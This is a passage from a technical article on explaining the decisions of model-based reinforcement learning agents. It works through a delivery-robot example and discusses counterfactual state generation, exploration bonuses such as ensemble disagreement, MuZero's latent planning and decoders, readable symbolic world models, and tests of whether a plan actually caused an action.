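The difference is statistically significant in every scenario. The overall comparison treats each person's four answers as independent, which somewhat overstates the certainty, but the separate tests don't have this problem. Even with the images, almost three-quarters of participants missed the removal of the non-essential object.

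Participants who saw the images also reported more satisfaction, more trust and a lower mental workload. They took about as long as the others, averaging 3.55 minutes per scenario compared with 3.68. The result for trust is hard to interpret because all four agents had just failed, so it isn't clear that people should have trusted them more. Also, one questionnaire item was about being wary of "the tool", which could mean the explanations.

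Two features of the experiment limit its conclusions. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agents by training each one in a single unchanging world, so that it would fail when something moved. They say they needed failures to explain. But the reverse model learned from the same unchanging world, so its images probably resemble that world before anything was moved. Participants could then find the cause of a failure by spotting the differences between two pictures.

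The control group received no explanation, so we can conclude only that the generated images were better than none for this task. A screenshot of the original kitchen might have helped people just as much without requiring a reverse model. Singh and colleagues also hope that users could learn to steer an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but they did not test this.

### Would the policy really choose the foil?

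The reverse model answers a slightly different question from the one the person asked. It learns which states tend to come before a given action and outcome. The person wants a state in which the agent's policy would choose that action. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the reverse model should learn for an earlier state s, given action a and next state s′, is proportional to

T(s′ | s, a) × b(a | s) × d(s)

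Here T is the transition function, b(a | s) is how often the agent took action a in state s during training, and d(s) is how often it was in that state. The agent's preferences affect the result through b, but b covers all the stored experience, including exploratory moves and the choices of earlier versions of the policy. A very common state can also be the result even if the agent rarely took the action there.

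Suppose that during training the delivery robot reached the junction 1,000 times with no barrier in sight and 20 times with a barrier in front of the short corridor. It took the long corridor on 50 of the visits without a barrier, always because it was exploring, and on all 20 visits with one. If a reverse model is given the robot's state one step into the long corridor, where the barrier is out of view, it should assign a probability of 50/70, or 71%, to there having been no barrier. It would most likely display an ordinary junction, where the robot usually chose the short corridor.

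Better training wouldn't necessarily solve this. The ordinary model predicts the outcome of the foil action from the agent's actual state, so working backwards from that outcome with the reverse model can always lead back to that state. In the coffee experiment, the reverse model was not trained on the altered kitchens, which may be why it produced a more helpful answer.

A simple check is to give the policy the generated state and see whether it picks the foil. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, define a counterfactual state as one in which the agent chooses the foil and which differs as little as possible from the original. They criticise an earlier method by Olson and colleagues because its training doesn't directly force the generated state to produce the foil, and they measure how often generated states change the agent's decision. Singh and colleagues report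 no such check, and their experiment doesn't replace it, because participants had to identify what the researchers had changed, not what the agent would do in the generated state.

Passing the check would not establish which part of the image matters. If the generated image adds a barrier to the junction and removes a crate, either change might have sent the robot down the long corridor. An engineer could make each change separately and run the policy after each one. Huber and colleagues give a clearer example from Pacman, in which the agent avoids the shortest path to a pill. In the generated image, the ghost near that path is gone, and the agent takes the path.

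## How does a model help explain exploration?

When a robot that explores by ε-greedy takes the worse corridor, the only explanation may be chance. The explanation is much the same for other simple schemes, such as adding noise to the agent's actions. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) write in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that such schemes are enough in some environments but tend to leave the agent stuck in those where rewards are rare.

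An agent with a model can look for plans that lead to something it doesn't know yet, so an odd move can be explained as a step in such a plan.

### A detour that pays over ten deliveries

Suppose the delivery robot starts work in a new building, where the short corridor is either always open or always blocked. The robot considers the two equally likely, and it has ten deliveries to make. As before, the short corridor returns 7 if it is open and 1 if it is blocked, and the long corridor returns 5.

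At even odds, the short corridor returns 4 on average on the first trip, so a robot that considered only this trip would take the long one. It would learn nothing about the short corridor, make the same choice nine more times and end up with 50. If it tries the short corridor first, there are two possibilities:

- The corridor is open. The robot uses it for all ten deliveries and earns 10 × 7 = 70.
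- The corridor is blocked. The robot earns 1 on the first trip, takes the long corridor on the other nine and earns 1 + 9 × 5 = 46.

Over ten deliveries, trying the short corridor first scores 58 on average, 8 more than the 50 from always going the long way. It loses 1 point on average on the first trip, but has a 50% chance of gaining 2 points on each of the nine later trips, an average gain of 9. This is a reason for the detour, but it applies only if there are at least three deliveries. With n deliveries, trying the short corridor first scores 6n − 2 on average, against 5n for always going the long way.

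A planner that compares fixed sequences of actions would never find this plan. Taking the short corridor on all ten trips earns 40 on average, taking it once and then the long one nine times earns 49, and taking the long one every time earns 50. Only a branching plan, which a tree search can produce, earns 58.

The robot also has to treat its own knowledge as part of the state. Caron and colleagues describe the formal version, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which each state combines the agent's situation with its current beliefs about how the environment works. An action can change both. So a robot at the junction that gives the short corridor a 50% chance of being open is in a different state from one at the same junction that knows the corridor is open.

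Planning over beliefs in this way quickly becomes impractical. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues note in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) that fully Bayesian approaches are hard to extend to inputs such as images. Most agents instead add a bonus to the score of any plan that leads somewhere unfamiliar.

### Ignorance and chance

The 58 depends on the corridor staying as it is. Suppose instead that the corridor is open or blocked at random on every trip, again at even odds. The short corridor still returns 4 on average, but the robot's first trip now teaches it nothing about the second. Trying the corridor once loses a point with no later benefit, so the robot no longer has a reason to take the detour, although it is just as unsure what it will find.

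More data would remove an agent's epistemic uncertainty but not its aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the classic failure of agents that confuse the two. An agent that seeks out whatever it predicts badly can keep watching a television that shows random noise, because it never gets better at predicting the next picture. "It went there because it could not predict what would happen" would be a faithful explanation, even though the agent had nothing to learn there.

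### The reward part and the information part

A common way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to train several models. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, train each model on a different subset of the agent's experience. If the data support a prediction, the models will probably all make it. If they don't, each model fills the gap in its own way and the predictions differ. For a given state and action, they measure this ensemble disagreement as

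disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a corridor that is either open or blocked, a fully confident prediction has 0 bits of entropy and a 50/50 prediction has 1 bit.

Suppose the robot has four models. In the building where the corridor never changes, two predict with certainty that it is open and two that it is blocked. Their average prediction is 50/50, so the disagreement is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the amount of information one trip would provide. In the building where the corridor changes at random, four well-trained models would all predict 50/50, and the disagreement would be 1 − 1 = 0. Shyam and colleagues show that this disagreement equals the expected information gain, which is how much the agent should expect its beliefs about the environment to change.

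Sekar and colleagues use a simpler measure in their agent, Plan2Explore. Five small networks each predict an encoded version of the next image, and the disagreement is the variance of their predictions:

D(s, a) = Σ over the K models of (prediction − average prediction)² ÷ (K − 1)

The robot's four models predict 1, 1, 0 and 0, where 1 means an open corridor and 0 means a blocked one. The average is 0.5, so D = 4 × 0.25 ÷ 3 = 1/3. If all four models instead predicted 0.5, D would be zero.

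An agent that also has a task can add the disagreement to the score of each plan:

score = predicted rewards + β × disagreement along the planned trajectory

The designer chooses β, which sets how strongly the agent favours the unknown. With β = 6, the robot's first trip looks like this:

| Plan | Reward part | Information part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 4 | 6 × 1/3 = 2 | 6 |
| Long corridor | 5 | 0 | 5 |

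These two columns show a person that the robot expects a worse delivery from the short corridor and chose it to gain information. The models' separate predictions also show that the robot could learn whether the corridor is open, since two models predict that it is and two predict that it is blocked.

However, the 2 in the information part does not forecast future gains. The earlier calculation valued the information at 9 points when nine more deliveries would follow, and the information would be worth nothing on the robot's last delivery. The bonus is 2 in both cases, so this robot would take the detour even on its last trip. Its explanation would be faithful and would show that the decision was bad. *How Hard is it to Confuse a World Model?* (2025) makes the more general criticism that exploration bonuses such as ensemble disagreement work well in practice but have no direct connection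 to what optimal exploration requires.

Bonuses that persist also distort the agent's values, because the agent pursues something other than its task. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses based on information gain shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain about the environment. The entries in the information column should therefore shrink toward zero as the robot gets to know the building, and any detours it still takes after that need a different explanation.

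### Do these agents really learn what they set out to learn?

If an agent goes somewhere because it has something to learn there, it should learn faster than an agent that wanders. Shyam and colleagues tested this on a chain of 50 states in which the agent can only move left or right, and in about half the states the two actions are swapped. Their agent used tree search to plan towards disagreement, and it explored every transition in around 15 episodes. Two model-free agents that also had exploration methods had covered only 40% of the transitions after 60 episodes.

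Plan2Explore receives no task reward while it explores, so its plans have only an information part. Sekar and colleagues then gave it tasks such as making a simulated body walk or run, and trained a policy for each one entirely inside its learned model. On many of the 20 tasks, the policies did almost as well as Dreamer, an earlier version of DreamerV3 that had received rewards throughout. This suggests that the disagreement had led the agent to information that was useful for the tasks.

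Plan2Explore uses its model for background planning, however, so there is no list of candidate plans to display.

*EpicWorldModel* (2026) is closer to the table above. Before acting, its agent scores sequences of actions by how well they lead to a goal, plus β times a disagreement term. Its ensemble consists of several predictions drawn from one model with built-in randomness, rather than predictions from several trained models. In the delivery robot example, this could confuse ignorance with chance again, because a single model that gives the corridor even odds would produce the same mixture of open and blocked predictions in both buildings.

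### When the unknown is several steps away

One step resolves the robot's uncertainty about the corridor. But an agent often has to cross familiar ground to reach something unfamiliar, and a person then wants to know where it is going.

Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, adapted tree search for this. Their search stores two numbers for every action in the tree, an estimated value and an uncertainty, and explores the branches with the highest

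value + β × uncertainty

The uncertainty comes from how unfamiliar the states in the tree are. The search passes it back towards the root together with the rewards, discounting it at each step. With γ = 0.9, an uncertainty of 2 three steps ahead adds 0.9³ × 2, or about 1.5, to the uncertainty at the root. A person who sees a large uncertainty next to the robot's first move can follow the branch down to the states it comes from.

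They tested the method on Deep Sea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row at every step and chooses between left and right. The only worthwhile reward is in the bottom right corner, and every step of the one path that leads there costs the agent a little. On a grid of 40 × 40, random moves would reach the reward less than once in 500 billion attempts. The results below are for agents based on MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model:

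| How the agent explores | Runs that found the reward | Average steps until it did |
|---|---|---|
| Passes uncertainty back through the search | 100% of 23 | 14,339 |
| Estimates uncertainty without the search | 57% of 21 | 29,945 |
| Ordinary MuZero | 0% of 20 | – |

The first two agents both measured what was unfamiliar, so the difference between them comes from using that measure in the search. Oren and colleagues also mapped how uncertain the agent was about the value of each state in the grid at different times in training. They used the maps to check their algorithm, but a similar map of a building could show a hospital manager which areas the robot still has to explore.

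The designer also chooses how to measure unfamiliarity. In a second experiment, the agent had to write short computer programs. One version counted every new state of the program as unfamiliar, while another measured unfamiliarity only from the example's input and output before and after the program ran. The second version found a correct program much earlier. The explanation "The robot went there because the place was unfamiliar" is therefore incomplete unless the person hearing it knows what counts as unfamiliar.

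### Goals and information in active inference

Active inference, a theory of behaviour from cognitive science, makes the split between reward and information part of its basic formula. An agent that follows the theory picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) breaks down as

expected free energy = −(extrinsic value) − (epistemic value)

The extrinsic value measures how well the agent's expected observations match its preferences. The epistemic value is the expected information gain. *Mind Dreamer*, a 2026 paper on world models, derives the same split but calls the extrinsic value "pragmatic value".

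Active inference expresses preferences as probabilities, and the extrinsic value is the expected logarithm of these probabilities. It therefore has the same units as the epistemic value, so the formula needs no β to weight one against the other. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* presents this as an advantage over methods that add an information bonus to an existing objective with little justification.

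But the designer still has to decide how much information is worth, now by choosing how strong the preferences are. One trip into the short, unknown corridor reveals 1 bit, or 0.69 in units of the natural logarithm. If the designer makes the log-probability of each outcome equal to its return, apart from a constant that is the same for both corridors, the short corridor scores 4 + 0.69 = 4.69 on the first trip and the long one scores 5, so the robot takes the long one. If the designer halves all the preferences, the short corridor scores 2 + 0.69 = 2.69 and the long one scores 2.5, so the robot explores the short one.

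*Scaling active inference* (2019) includes a further term for what the agent expects to learn about its model's parameters. With separate terms, an explanation could show whether the robot makes a trip to see if a corridor is open now or to learn how often it is open.

In *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), a simulated rat in a maze had no preference for any location, so it moved only to find out "what would happen if I did that". It covered the maze while avoiding places it had already visited. When its preference for the centre was restored, it had to balance reaching the centre with exploring.

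A term's name may not match its effect, though. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) found that the epistemic value can encourage or discourage exploration, depending on how the designer defines its probability distributions. One agent that minimised expected free energy almost always chose the action "down". A display that labelled part of this agent's score "information" would have been misleading.

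### What a model-free agent can offer

Model-free agents can explore deliberately too. The simplest method counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, N(s, a), and adds a bonus of β/√N(s, a). If the robot has taken the short corridor once and the long one 25 times, the bonuses are β and β/5. "The robot had tried this corridor only once" is then a faithful explanation that requires no model. Caron and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these counts can be interpreted as a form of information gain.

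A person can also see reward and information separately without a model. A model-free agent can learn one Q-value for the reward and another for the exploration bonus, and a display can show both. The second Q-value also includes bonuses from unfamiliar states further on, so the agent can cross familiar states to reach them. In the Deep Sea experiments, a model-free agent called Bootstrapped DQN explored effectively by training an ensemble of Q-values instead of an ensemble of models.

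But a Q-value for novelty is a single number, just like a Q-value for reward. A high value for the left-hand door means that something unfamiliar probably lies in that direction, but it doesn't show whether that is the storeroom or the lift, or how the agent would get there. A visit count of 1 also doesn't show that what remains unknown about the corridor is whether it is blocked. The search by Oren and colleagues shows the difference well because, in the runs in the table, it measured unfamiliarity with ordinary visit counts and got the route from the model.

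Model-free bonuses can be out of date as well. Sekar and colleagues point out that these agents usually calculate novelty only after reaching a state, so they learn to return to places that were new on the last visit but no longer are. When the researchers restricted their own agent to novelty within one step of its past experience, it did worse.

### When disagreement misleads

A bonus for ensemble disagreement stops rewarding noise only after the models have seen enough of it. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) reports that the bonus fell almost to zero on random transitions once the agent had collected enough samples. In a simulated building with a television, this agent explored better than one that sought out prediction errors. Before the models have enough samples, noise can still attract an agent. If the robot has made only a few trips through a randomly blocked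 corridor, one model may predict an 80% chance that it is open and another 30%, only because they trained on different trips. When Shyam and colleagues added a state with random outcomes to the chain, their agent still explored it but took longer.

The opposite error occurs when the models agree about something none of them has learned to predict. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found this error in the type of latent model that Dreamer and Plan2Explore use. They trained agents on four simulated movement tasks, used the models to predict 50 steps ahead, and compared the predicted body positions with those the same actions produced in the simulator. When a rollout started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in the predicted positions kept growing. The predicted trajectories had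 apparently drifted back towards familiar states.

For the delivery robot, this would be like imagining a walk into an unknown wing that turns into the corridor outside the kitchen after a few steps. The models would agree about the rest of the walk, so the information part of the plan would be too small. Berger and colleagues did not test how this affects exploration, but they found disagreement informative about single steps. So "the next room is unfamiliar" is probably a safer explanation than "there is nothing to learn beyond it".

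*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) goes further, arguing that existing uncertainty estimates stay low for exactly the situations the model has never encountered. This problem also matters outside exploration, because designers use disagreement as a warning that a plan may be wrong. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that subtracts disagreement from the reward instead of adding it, so that the agent avoids unfamiliar situations.

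No study appears to have measured whether people understand exploration better when they can see what an agent expects to learn. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, 70 people had to find the causes of failures, but they did not have to tell exploratory moves from mistakes. A simple test would be to show people the robot's first trip down the short corridor and ask what it will do on its second trip. Someone who has seen the calculation of 58 against 50 can work out that the robot will use the short corridor again if it was open and the long one if it was not. This is much harder to predict knowing only that the first choice was random.

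## Can the predicted states be read?

"There is a 90% chance that the short corridor is open" works as an explanation only because the delivery robot's model has a state called "open corridor". Many agents that learn from images have no such states. Their models predict latent states, the vectors of learned numbers that the coffee-making agents also used, so a planned trajectory is a list of vectors. If the robot used such a model, its predicted next state might be (0.31, −1.20, 0.07, ...). A person could still read the predicted rewards, which are ordinary numbers, but couldn't tell what events the model predicts will lead to them.

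### Why agents plan over latent states

A colour image of 96 × 96 pixels, the size that DeepMind's MuZero uses for Atari video games, contains 27,648 numbers. A planner that worked with images would have to predict all of them for every step of every future it evaluates. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, who introduced MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), judged such planning computationally intractable for large problems. A latent state can be much more compact because, as Oh explains, it can leave out details irrelevant to the task.

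Some latent models still have to reproduce the whole image during training. Schrittwieser and colleagues dropped this requirement because, they argue, such models use most of their capacity on details that may not matter, like the pattern of the floor in the robot's corridor.

### How MuZero plans

MuZero consists of three neural networks:

- The representation network turns the latest observations into a latent state. In Atari games, these are the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them.
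- The dynamics network takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state.
- The prediction network takes a latent state and outputs a policy and a value.

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search over latent states. At each branching point, it follows the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) ÷ (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the action's average result so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(s, a) is the action's probability under the prediction network's policy, N(s, a) is how many times the search has tried the action in this state, and N(s) is the total for all actions there. The factor c grows slowly with the number of visits. At the end of a branch, the dynamics network adds one new latent state and the prediction network estimates its value. MuZero repeats this process 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in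 Atari games. It then picks a move at random, with the most visited moves more likely to be chosen. How much the search improves on the prediction network's policy varies between games.

For training, MuZero takes a stored sequence from an earlier game, encodes the first observation and runs the dynamics network for five steps, using the actions that it really took. This is called unrolling the model. The training then reduces the sum

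loss = Σ over steps 0 to 5 of (reward error + value error + policy error) + a penalty on large network weights

The reward error compares the predicted reward with the one MuZero received. The value error compares the predicted value with the final result in board games, and with the rewards of the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the rest in Atari games. The policy error compares the predicted probabilities with each action's share of the visits in the search.

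No term in this sum compares a predicted state with a real one. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". This did not hurt MuZero's play. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and it beat the best earlier model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari games.

### Different models with the same values

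Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, formalised the idea behind such models. They start from a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a value to every state. Two models are value equivalent for these sets if, for every policy π and every function v, they give the same result in every state s for

Σ over a of π(a | s) × [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × v(s′) ]

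This is one step of the Bellman equation, so models that produce the same result are interchangeable for a planner that uses only these policies and values.

They can still make very different predictions. In the delivery robot's correct model, the short corridor's value of 6.4 combines a reward of −1 for the first step with a 90% chance of an open corridor, worth 8, and a 10% chance of a blocked one, worth 2. Suppose a second model predicts a 70% chance of an open corridor and a 30% chance that the robot will find itself one step along the long corridor, which is worth 6. The value is again −1 + 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.4. The robot makes the same choice with either model, but an explanation based on the second would wrongly include the possibility that the robot enters one corridor and comes out in the other.

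A further requirement can rule out the second model. If the long corridor were one step longer, the position inside it would be worth 5. The correct model would still give 6.4 for the short corridor, but the second model would give 6.1. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as more policies and functions are required, until only the correct model remains. With a finite number of states and actions, ruling out every other model takes as many independent functions as there are states and as many independent policies as there are actions. An agent that learns one task may have to meet far fewer requirements.

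Grimm and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a simpler model can support planning equally well. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that such models can ignore aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task. But people may want to know about those aspects. If passers-by never affect the robot's rewards, its model can leave them out, and then a nurse can't use the model to find out whether the robot predicts meeting anyone in the corridor.

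MuZero's dynamics network also predicts only one next state for each action. If a corridor is open 90% of the time, and is worth 8 when open and 2 when blocked, the network would have to produce a single latent state worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4, which matches neither the open corridor nor the blocked one.

### Early pictures of the latent space

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, looked at what MuZero's latent states contain. They trained small agents on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The true state consists of only two numbers, the car's position and its velocity, and the latent state had four, so the researchers could project it into three dimensions and plot it.

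The grid of positions and velocities was bent and stretched in the plot but still largely recognisable, although nothing in the training required the model to preserve it. States that the car could quickly reach from one another lay close together, while states with similar positions and velocities but very different values lay far apart.

The researchers then followed the same drive in two ways. First, the representation network encoded each real observation. Then it encoded only the initial observation, and the dynamics network predicted each later latent state from the one before. The predicted path usually ran through a completely different region of the latent space, even though both paths describe the same moments. MuZero can still plan well if both paths lead to the right rewards, values and policies. But the mismatch is a problem for explanation, because a program that has learned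 to interpret encoded observations may fail on the predicted states that make up a plan.

De Vries and colleagues tried two additions to the training loss. One pulls the predicted latent states towards the encoded ones, and the other trains a decoder to recover the real observation from each predicted latent state. Both made the agents learn faster on MountainCar, but neither helped on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

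### MuZero with a decoder

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) used a decoder on larger problems. They trained a separate MuZero agent for each of five games: Go on a 9 × 9 board, Gomoku, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoder learned to reconstruct the current observation and the observations after each of the five unrolled steps. For the Atari games, they weighted the reconstruction error by 25, compared with 1 for the board games, and added a term that pulls predicted latent states towards encoded ones.

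To find out whether the decoder affected play, they also trained an agent without one for each game:

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 Go (Elo rating) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout (average score) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman (average score) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (average score) | 19.65 | 20.07 |

The Elo ratings come from 200 games against the agent without a decoder, whose rating is fixed at 1,000. A lead of 89 points corresponds to winning about five out of every eight games. The decoder probably didn't cause this lead, because when Guei and colleagues varied the weights of the two additional terms, the ratings in Go ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend. They conclude that adding a decoder doesn't significantly affect play.

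The decoder placed the stones correctly on both boards for positions from recent training games. In the Atari games, most outlines were right, but the ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts were blurry in Ms. Pacman. The pictures were worse for situations from the start of training, which the finished agents rarely saw.

For planning, it matters more whether the decoder can also read predicted states. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for a few steps but blurry after 20. Even when the researchers unrolled a whole game from the first move, the decoded positions followed the course of the real ones. In the Atari games, the decoded states followed the real ones only if the model restarted from a real observation five steps earlier. In longer rollouts, the paddle, the ghosts, the ball and the score became blurry or wrong. Guei and colleagues suggest that this may be because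 training unrolls the model for only five steps. A decoded Atari plan is therefore much less reliable beyond the fifth step, though the board games show that the limit also depends on what the model has to predict.

Guei and colleagues also decoded a search tree from Gomoku, in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. Some nodes in the tree represented impossible positions. In one, a player had put a stone on an occupied point, and in another, White completed a row of five after Black had already won. These positions can appear because MuZero's search checks which moves are legal only at the root and continues past the end of a game. AlphaZero uses the rules to check moves and detect the end of a game throughout its search, while MuZero relies on what its networks have learned.

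White's late row did not change the predicted value, which still favoured Black, and in other games the values stayed accurate for about ten steps after the end. The search can therefore visit nodes past the end of a game without much harm. These nodes are confusing to a person reading the tree, because a line in which both players win looks like a serious error. The decoded boards at these nodes were blurry, which gives a viewer some warning. But MuZero's tree can't be used to report a proven win, as the Ludii program's could in Breakthrough, because nothing in it marks the game as over.

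An agent can still choose good moves when its predicted states are inaccurate. The search averages many predicted values, and in Go and Gomoku the errors partly cancelled out, so both agents played better with more simulations. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors had accumulated in the deeper branches.

### What does a decoded picture prove?

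The missing ball in Breakout shows that a decoder can omit something the agent needs. The player's only task is to hit the ball with the paddle, so an agent that scores over 350 points must be using information about where the ball is. But the ball covers only a few of the 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out adds very little to the reconstruction error. How much an object affects this error depends on its size in the picture, which can have little to do with how much it matters to the planner.

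The quality of the pictures also depends on the reconstruction weight used in training. The decoded Breakout frames were mostly incorrect at weights of 15 or less and much better at 25 and 35. But with the additional term for predicted states switched on, agents with the lower weights scored higher, at about 383 compared with about 359. A bad picture may therefore reflect the decoder more than what the agent has learned.

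A decoded image can also show something that the latent state doesn't contain, because the decoder has weights of its own and can learn what usually appears in an image. If every corridor in the training images had a fire extinguisher on the left, the delivery robot's decoder could draw one in every predicted corridor, even if the latent state contained no information about it. Even if the latent state did contain that information, the prediction network might not use it to calculate the value.

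Blur is also ambiguous. If a corridor is blocked on one trip in ten and the model predicts only one state for it, a decoder that minimises squared error would ideally draw the average of the two cases, with a barrier at 10% strength. A viewer couldn't tell whether the faint barrier meant a small chance of a blockage or a state the model had not learned properly.

Finally, training with a decoder changes the agent. The reconstruction error forces the latent states to keep details that MuZero could otherwise discard. Guei and colleagues found that agents trained with and without a decoder play about equally well, but their latent states may still differ, and nobody decoded those of the original agents. An engineer could instead freeze a finished agent and train a decoder on its latent states. This would leave the agent unchanged, but the decoder could recover only the details that those states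 contain, and it would have to learn from predicted states as well as encoded ones. DreamerV3's normal training already includes a decoder, so its decoded pictures at least come from the agent that people actually use.

### States with names from the start

Designers can also decide what the states mean before training begins. Yu and colleagues, for example, reduced StarCraft to six named variables. For a simple machine, equations with variables such as speed and temperature may be enough. A language model can predict the next state as a sentence. Designers can also divide the latent state by object. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a search like MuZero's that uses a set of vectors, called slots, instead of one large vector. Slots can show which object a prediction is about, but each slot is still a list of learned numbers.

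*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) gives every part of the state a name. In its game Two Rooms, an agent on a 9 × 15 grid has to avoid lava, step on a button to open a door, and reach a goal. A neural network looks at the image and estimates how true it is that each cell contains the agent, the goal, a wall, lava, the button or the door. Written rules then predict the next state. Under one rule, if the agent moves right and there is no wall in the cell to its right, it will be in that cell at the next step. A person can therefore follow a plan cell by cell without a decoder.

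The only labels for each recorded game are answers to questions such as whether the agent ever reached the goal. The network has to learn which shapes in the image are walls or lava by making its states consistent with the rules.

Andreoni and colleagues compared their model with LeWorldModel, which uses ordinary latent states. Each had to solve 100 test problems, and the researchers repeated the comparison with ten training runs. They also used a second game, Ice Slider, in which the agent slides until it hits a rock or the edge of the grid. With the better of two planning methods for the named states, the results included:

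| Task | Named states | Latent states |
|---|---|---|
| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100% | 69.1% |
| Ice Slider, in the fewest possible moves | 100% | 3.6% |
| Two Rooms, with a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9% | 7.2% |

Having readable states did not make this model perform worse in these games, but the table doesn't show that readable states improve planning. The researchers wrote out the complete rules of each game for their model, while LeWorldModel learned them from examples. For the third task, they also gave their model the new rules for the door, whereas LeWorldModel had trained only with a door that stays open. They gave LeWorldModel some advantages too, including rewards at every step and a chance to replan after every five actions.

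This readability requires someone to know all the rules in advance. The method also assumes that nothing happens by chance and that a single image shows everything relevant. It can't handle a corridor that is blocked on one trip in ten, or a building whose rules nobody can write down.

Andreoni and colleagues also tried to read LeWorldModel's latent states. They trained a linear probe, a very simple program that learns from labelled examples which numbers indicate which concept. On states encoded from real images, the probe recognised the concepts as well as their own model did. As with the decoded Atari games, predicted states were harder to read. The probe became less accurate over longer rollouts, which the researchers attribute to errors that build up in the learned dynamics.

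A state's name can also be wrong. When Andreoni and colleagues trained their network with a different way of evaluating the logical rules, it failed to learn the concepts from any amount of data they tried, yet its outputs would still have been labelled "wall" and "lava". The network can also satisfy some rules trivially, for instance by predicting that the agent is in no cell, and the researchers had to adjust the training to prevent this. Someone therefore has to check named states against real images before relying on them.

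Programs that write their own rules could remove much of the manual work. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a collection of game-like puzzles without instructions. The agent's environment model is code. Whenever the code makes a wrong prediction, the agent treats the mismatch as a counterexample and rewrites the code. The agent's guess about the game's goal is also written as a condition in the code, so a person can check both what the agent expects to happen and what it is trying to achieve.

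Early code models worked mostly in simple and often deterministic worlds, according to *One Life to Learn* (2025). That paper extends the approach to a more complex game with random events and learns from a single episode. *Schema* (2026) mentions PoE-World, which combines many small programs into a model that predicts probabilities. But Andreoni and colleagues point out that some programs written by language models accept only symbolic inputs. An agent with a camera would need another network to convert its images into symbols, and that network could convert them incorrectly.

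For the delivery robot, such a program might contain a line that sets the chance of an open corridor to 90%. An engineer who knows that builders have moved in could change it to 50%, and the robot would take the long corridor on its next trip. MuZero's latent state has no single number she could change this way.

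## Did the plan cause the action?

If changing the robot's prediction from 90% to 50% sends it down the other corridor, the 90% prediction was one of the reasons for its original choice. The same method can test whether an explanation is faithful. An engineer works out what the explanation implies the agent would have done with a different prediction. She then changes that prediction inside the model, keeps the camera image and everything else the same, and checks whether the agent makes the implied choice.

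For example, "It took the short corridor because it was probably open" implies that the robot would still take the short corridor if the chance of it being open were 80%, but would take the long one if the chance were 50%, which is below the two-thirds threshold. If the robot takes the short corridor both times, it had some other reason. An agent that chooses partly at random has to be tested many times at each probability, because a single changed action could be a coincidence.

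How an agent should respond depends on how it turns predictions into actions. Here are four designs, ordered by how closely the plan determines the choice:

| Design | What picks the next action | Effect of changing a predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model-predictive control | The sequence with the highest score | The action changes as soon as a sequence with a different first action scores higher |
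| TD-MPC2, a planner with a policy network | A random draw that favours high-scoring sequences, some of them proposed by the network | The odds change, provided that a good alternative is among the candidates |
| MuZero | Visit counts, which depend on predicted values and on a policy network | The odds change, but the network's preferences may outweigh the new value |
| Dyna and DreamerV3 | A policy or values that the agent learned earlier | None until the agent trains on the changed prediction |

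### When the best plan wins

In the routine that Nagabandi and colleagues used, only the predicted scores and the sequences the agent happened to sample affect the choice, so the plan passes the test by design.

This is true even of steps that the agent never carries out. Suppose the robot enters the short corridor, finds a barrier and takes the detour. It didn't make the delivery it had predicted for the third step, but that prediction was still part of why it entered the corridor. The later steps of a plan can therefore be good reasons for what the agent has just done, even though they are poor evidence of what it will do.

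A prediction can pass the test and still be a poor answer to a "why not" question. For example, the robot would take the long corridor if the predicted cost of the first step into the short one rose from 1 to 3. But that cost doesn't explain why the robot prefers the short corridor, because the first step into the long corridor also costs 1.

TD-MPC2, which controls simulated bodies, plans in a more complicated way, as described in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026). The agent starts with a mixture of random action sequences and sequences from its policy network. It scores each one by its predicted rewards plus a terminal value, samples new sequences based on the best ones, and repeats the scoring and sampling several times. It then picks one sequence at random, favoring those with higher scores, and executes the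 first action in that sequence.

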